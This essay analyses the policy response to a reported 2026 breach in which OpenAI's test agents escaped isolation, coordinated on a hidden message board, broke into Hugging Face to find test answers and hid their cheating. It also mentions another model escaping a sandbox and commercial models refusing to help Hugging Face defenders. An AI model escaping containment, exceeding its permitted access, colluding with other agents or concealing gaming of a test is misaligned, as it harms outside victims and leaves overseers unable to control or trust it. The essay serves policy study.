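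Warning people about a crisis in advance also risks a false alarm. In 1976 American health officials feared a repeat of the deadly influenza of 1918 after a new strain infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme when some vaccinated people developed a paralysing illness. Acting may still have been reasonable given what officials knew that spring, but the episode damaged trust in public health. AI researchers who predict a disaster by a certain year also risk losing the public's trust if the year passes without one.

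Early discussion can also divide people before there is any event to interpret. Once the parties have taken sides on AI, as American ones began to do in September 2026, their supporters may read the next incident as proof of what they already thought. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that dangerous virus research became harder to restrict after COVID because the subject was by then so political. British party leaders avoided some of this division over embryo research by letting members of Parliament vote according to conscience. That would be harder with AI because large companies and national security are involved.

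Collingridge recommended that governments make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than wait, so that being wrong does less damage. For AI, this favours preparing procedures over predicting a particular disaster. A duty to report serious incidents, an independent body to investigate them, and a power to halt a model for a limited time would be useful after many kinds of accident, and a legislature could repeal any of them if they proved unnecessary. A permanent ban on a line of research would be harder to undo. But the same advice also counts against letting companies take steps that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download.

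## The Hugging Face breach of 2026 and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into computers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and nobody was injured. Governments, companies and campaigners have since had almost five months to respond, so the case is the fullest test so far of whether an event turns concern about AI into policy.

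### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past both restrictions, set up their own message board, and searched other companies' systems for the answers to their test. At Hugging Face, they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

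Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. Some agents refused to join in. Another hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO".

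The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed OpenAI would also check how they had found them.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One of its teams had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how serious it was. The company also ran this test without switching on its software for monitoring models' written reasoning. It later found that this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's first alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

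### From disclosure to calls for a slowdown

Hugging Face had caught the intruders by then. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company could not tell whose system it was. When its staff asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack, the models refused because the requests looked like attempts at hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

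On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible and called the incident "unprecedented". Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were pressing the company for details. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

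Two days after the admission, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill, described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, to report incidents, and to preserve the records. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm. The bill would apply to companies with at least 500 million dollars in AI revenue, and penalties could reach 20 million dollars a day.

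More cases came out over the next two weeks. Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Meta disclosed another case on 6 August. On 3 August, leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that, on the same day, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its evidence.

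OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). In its report of 26 August, the company called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world and said its largest planned training run was still on hold.

On 9 September Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry into the breach. In a letter quoted in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026), he called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", complained that it had redacted important details from its report, and asked 16 questions. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from the two parties demanded information separately.

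On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wanted the government to grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that rival companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption. Six days later, some chatbot subscribers sued Amodei's and Altman's companies, alleging that the executives' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

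That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. By November, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

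### The accord and the autumn

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies met at the White House and announced a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also said they would work to ensure that their AI did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

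Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so it allows for tougher measures.

The next day Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI, which Altman declined to attend. Hawley wanted a simple liability rule, "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, suggested making companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, when AI agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule would probably not have covered the breach, since it injured nobody and a website for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure.

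On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the breach under California's computer-access law. It asked for a court order barring the company's agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and did not seek damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". On 16 November the state of California also sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

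On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with them but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and would be easy to game.

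The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. By then they will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

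A day later Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies to its questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the investigations could open in December and cover the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other firms. The decision might be delayed until January, according to a Taiwanese report, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026).

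The Commission first relied on documents the companies volunteered, found them inadequate, and then sent each company two formal requests for information. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies answered, but the Commission would not publish the number of incidents.

### What had become law

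| Date (2026) | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 16 and 21 July | Disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI | Attention |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, not enacted |
| 3 August | Letters from House members and state attorneys general | Attention |
| 18 August | OpenAI's pause in some training | Voluntary step by one company |
| 26 August | OpenAI's report | Attention |
| 9 September | Hawley's inquiry | Attention |
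| 12 September | Amodei's call to slow down | Attention |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill, not enacted |
| 29 September | Non-profit's lawsuit against OpenAI | Litigation |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary pledge |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | Attention |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Litigation |
| 30 November | OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits | Proposed voluntary pledge |
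| 3 December | Deadlines for auditors and controls | Voluntary pledge |
| 4 December | Reported plans for EU investigations | Possible enforcement of a 2024 law |

By early December, Congress had enacted none of the bills in the table. Trump signed an executive order on the day of the accord, but it only told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The binding rules in use against the companies, such as the EU's AI Act and California's computer-access law, predated the breach.

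The European case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the first test of how the rules are enforced, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to it. Barry Scannell, an Irish lawyer, thinks it clearly does not. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test and affects the European market, and that Hugging Face has European customers. According to Bloomberg, the Commission might also avoid the problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk.

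### Why this incident registered

AI systems had already done similar things without causing much of a stir. Digital Spirits, a newsletter on AI policy, lists several cases from the nine months before the breach:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations.
- Between December and February an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records. Claude also identified a water utility's control systems as a target without being asked.
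- In April Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages.
- On 1 July a security firm described what appeared to be the first ransomware attacker run entirely by AI.

Few people heard of the Mexican attack, though it did far more damage than the Hugging Face breach. This fits Birkland's finding that the amount of damage poorly predicts the response.

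According to the newsletter, the July breach stood out because it made a good story and came from an authoritative source. OpenAI itself said publicly that the event mattered, whereas Anthropic put the Mythos escape deep in a 244-page document, and lesser-known security firms reported the Mexican attack. That is probably part of the answer, but Anthropic had also publicised the Chinese operation, which made front pages, and the urgency was still gone within a month.

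Who was to blame may explain more of the difference. In the Chinese and Mexican cases, human criminals or spies were misusing a product, so people could see these as ordinary hacking with better tools. No human attacker was involved in July, so only the developers could be held responsible. The victim was also a well-known company that disclosed the breach before OpenAI did, which would have made it hard for OpenAI to treat the matter as an internal fault.

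Policymakers in Washington were already nervous by July. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, said in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) that the breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos's hacking ability had alarmed policymakers. The earlier cases that officials ignored may therefore have helped prepare them to notice this one. Nobody can say which difference between the cases mattered most, because there are so few cases and they differ in so many ways.

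### A real warning, or hype?

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype*, published eight days after OpenAI's admission, the law professor Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI had turned a security failure into an advertisement by describing its models as so capable and persistent that they had escaped confinement. She thought the evidence better supported a more ordinary account, in which a company switched off its safeguards, built a poor test environment and exposed someone else to harm.

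She borrows the term "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its own power. She worries that such criticism produces the wrong rules. A kill switch is the obvious remedy for an overpowerful machine, but the remedies for a careless company are compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for internal tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Governments also find it hard to replace a bad rule once companies have built their procedures around it, as Europe's cookie notices show.

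Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, wrote that if he had committed a crime like this, lawyers would have written his press release, "not my marketing team" (Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*).

Many people who work on AI safety thought the warning was real. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Fortune that the breach was clear evidence that society does not know how to build such agents safely, and he later told the Senate, "These are our warning shots." Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, said people had dismissed such behaviour as science fiction until recently. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the idea that the breach was a marketing stunt "ridiculous". The incident was unlikely to attract customers, since OpenAI lost control of its models, they attacked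 one of its partners, and the company took days to notice.

Klonick does not think that OpenAI staged the breach, so much of this reply does not address her argument. Later evidence supports her account of the company. In its report, OpenAI admits that it had left its monitors off and missed early signs. It also admits that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it tested them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. On the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier.

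The same report makes it harder to blame the breach on carelessness alone. OpenAI had tested the environment meant to contain the agents, and they got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. The agents had also cheated and communicated secretly more often as training went on. Platformer argues that a careless company and a dangerous model can both be part of the explanation.

She is right that a kill switch would not have prevented this breach. No one was watching OpenAI's test, which the company could already stop and began to stop once it noticed the attack. But the Lieu–Moran bill would also require incident reports and preserved records, which would help with the problem she describes, so the bill is less misguided than its name suggests. Wallich and Klonick agree that most existing AI rules do not cover companies' internal use of models, where this breach began.

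Their main disagreement is over whether better containment will be enough for the next model. If it is, ordinary company regulation will do, but if models learn to defeat containment faster than companies can improve it, companies may have to slow down. On 20 September, less than four weeks after describing its new safeguards, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models, until 1 October, because a research model had gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Another escape does not prove that containment cannot work, but it suggests that the problem is not simple to fix.

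### The case against binding rules

The main argument against binding rules was competition with China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage. This is the problem in a stag hunt, a game in which players cooperate only if they are confident that the others will.

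Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China would let AI agents operate uncontrolled. Its government already severely restricts the internet and social media, and an agent that ignores its instructions threatens any government that values control. The point is reasonable for agents that escape, but it does not show that China would slow its AI research.

The argument from competition is also much stronger against some rules than others. If China ignored a ban on superintelligence, the United States could lose its lead. But American companies gain no advantage over China when their agents attack other American companies, and requiring companies to report break-ins, or to switch on monitoring software they already own, would delay research very little.

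Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to defend itself because American ones refused to help. Within two weeks of Hugging Face disclosing the breach, Nvidia had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open models as security tools, which Platformer describes as mostly a lobbying effort. Delangue told Fortune that defenders need models without restrictions. People thus also used the breach to argue for fewer limits on AI, much as DeepSeek's success had helped those who wanted faster development. Robert Trager of Oxford expected governments to restrict open models anyway, but thought they would then be obliged to protect companies.

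Hugging Face did not ask for regulation, which is unusual for a victim. After an oil spill, fishermen and local residents normally demand restraints on the oil companies, but Delangue thanked OpenAI's team and called the autonomous attack "quite mind-blowing". The pressure for a law therefore had to come from campaigners and politicians.

The Trump administration had opposed binding rules from the start. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, had accused Anthropic of spreading fear to bring about complicated rules that would keep out smaller competitors. After the accord, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility", and he seemed to consider that sufficient. The industry also had money and access. Brockman and his wife gave 25 million dollars in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times.

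### Which proposals were ready

Several responses to the breach relied on ideas that people in Washington were already discussing. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026). On 2 June, Trump ordered officials to set up a similar voluntary process, with access 30 days before release, and ruled out using the order to create compulsory licences.

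The same day, members of Congress had a draft of a broad federal law, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Trahan. Representative Jay Obernolte presented it as a clear federal framework and invited comments, but Gizmodo emphasised that it would restrict the states' power to regulate AI. Anyone who wanted federal safety rules after July could therefore work from an existing draft, but it also involved a dispute over state powers that had little to do with escaping agents.

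By mid-July the White House was also considering a self-regulating body for AI companies, modelled on the one American brokers use to regulate themselves. The accord is much closer to that plan than to either bill. The 2023 pause letter had already called for outside audits.

Work on the kill-switch bill probably began before the breach, because two days is very little time to write and agree on a bipartisan bill. Lieu has also justified the bill by pointing to 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline because there was no law designed for AI emergencies. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he wrote. On 6 August he wanted the bill passed in 2026, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

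OpenAI had also set a threshold in its own safety policy. If a model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, the policy says, the company will halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Platformer asked whether the July models had crossed that threshold and got no answer, and the threshold does little good if the company can decline to say whether it applies.

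### The public's part

Citizens had no organised part in the response. Neither the federal government nor any of the companies convened a citizens' assembly on the breach, and the accord came out of a private lunch for executives. Voters could answer polls, write to Congress or vote in the midterm elections, where AI was not a priority for most of them.

Campaign groups did more. Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI supported the kill-switch bill, and another non-profit took OpenAI to court. Such groups can claim to represent widespread concerns, but nobody elected them or chose them by lottery.

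The public also lacked information about the government's response, so an assembly would have had trouble reviewing it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump on 9 September, asked him to publish the framework under which the government reviews new models, because the process was confidential. In October, Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had adopted a charter. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre, which is meant to be independent, had been told to report informally to a White House office.

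By September the open questions included how much delay people would accept for safety and whether companies should set the limits themselves. An assembly could have considered both questions, but no government had prepared a way to refer them to an assembly, and choosing and briefing the members takes months.

### What the breach caused

Much of what happened after July would have happened anyway, or had several causes.

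The breach clearly caused the responses that dealt directly with it, such as OpenAI's August report, Hawley's inquiry and the lawsuits over the attack. It also led Anthropic to search its records, and the search found more incidents. The breach almost as clearly caused OpenAI's August pause, although the company said it was also preparing for the abilities of its next model, Astra.

It is harder to judge how much the breach contributed to the accord. The promise about AI that hacks into other systems almost certainly comes from the July incidents. But by late September Trump also faced Amodei's call for a slowdown, warnings from Anthropic researchers about human extinction, opposition to data centres, and an election in five weeks. The breach helps to explain why there was an accord that month and what it covered. Making the accord voluntary followed the administration's existing policy.

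Amodei's appeal and the bill to ban superintelligence have weaker links to the breach. Amodei had worried about the pace of AI for years, and campaigners had sought a ban long before July. The breach gave them an example and a larger audience, but it may have affected the timing of the appeal and the bill more than their content.

Before the Hugging Face breach, EU legislators had already set 2 August as the date the Commission would gain its enforcement powers, and the breach gave it a first case. If the Commission eventually fines OpenAI, the fine will result from both the breach and a law that already existed.

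The American response to the July breach looks modest compared with the government's actions in June. That month, the Commerce Department's export controls made two models unavailable to everyone, including Anthropic's own employees, for about two weeks. The government imposed those controls after Amazon found a way around a model's safeguards, before any known attack. The July breach had a victim, a confession and months of news coverage, but the federal government imposed nothing comparable on OpenAI.
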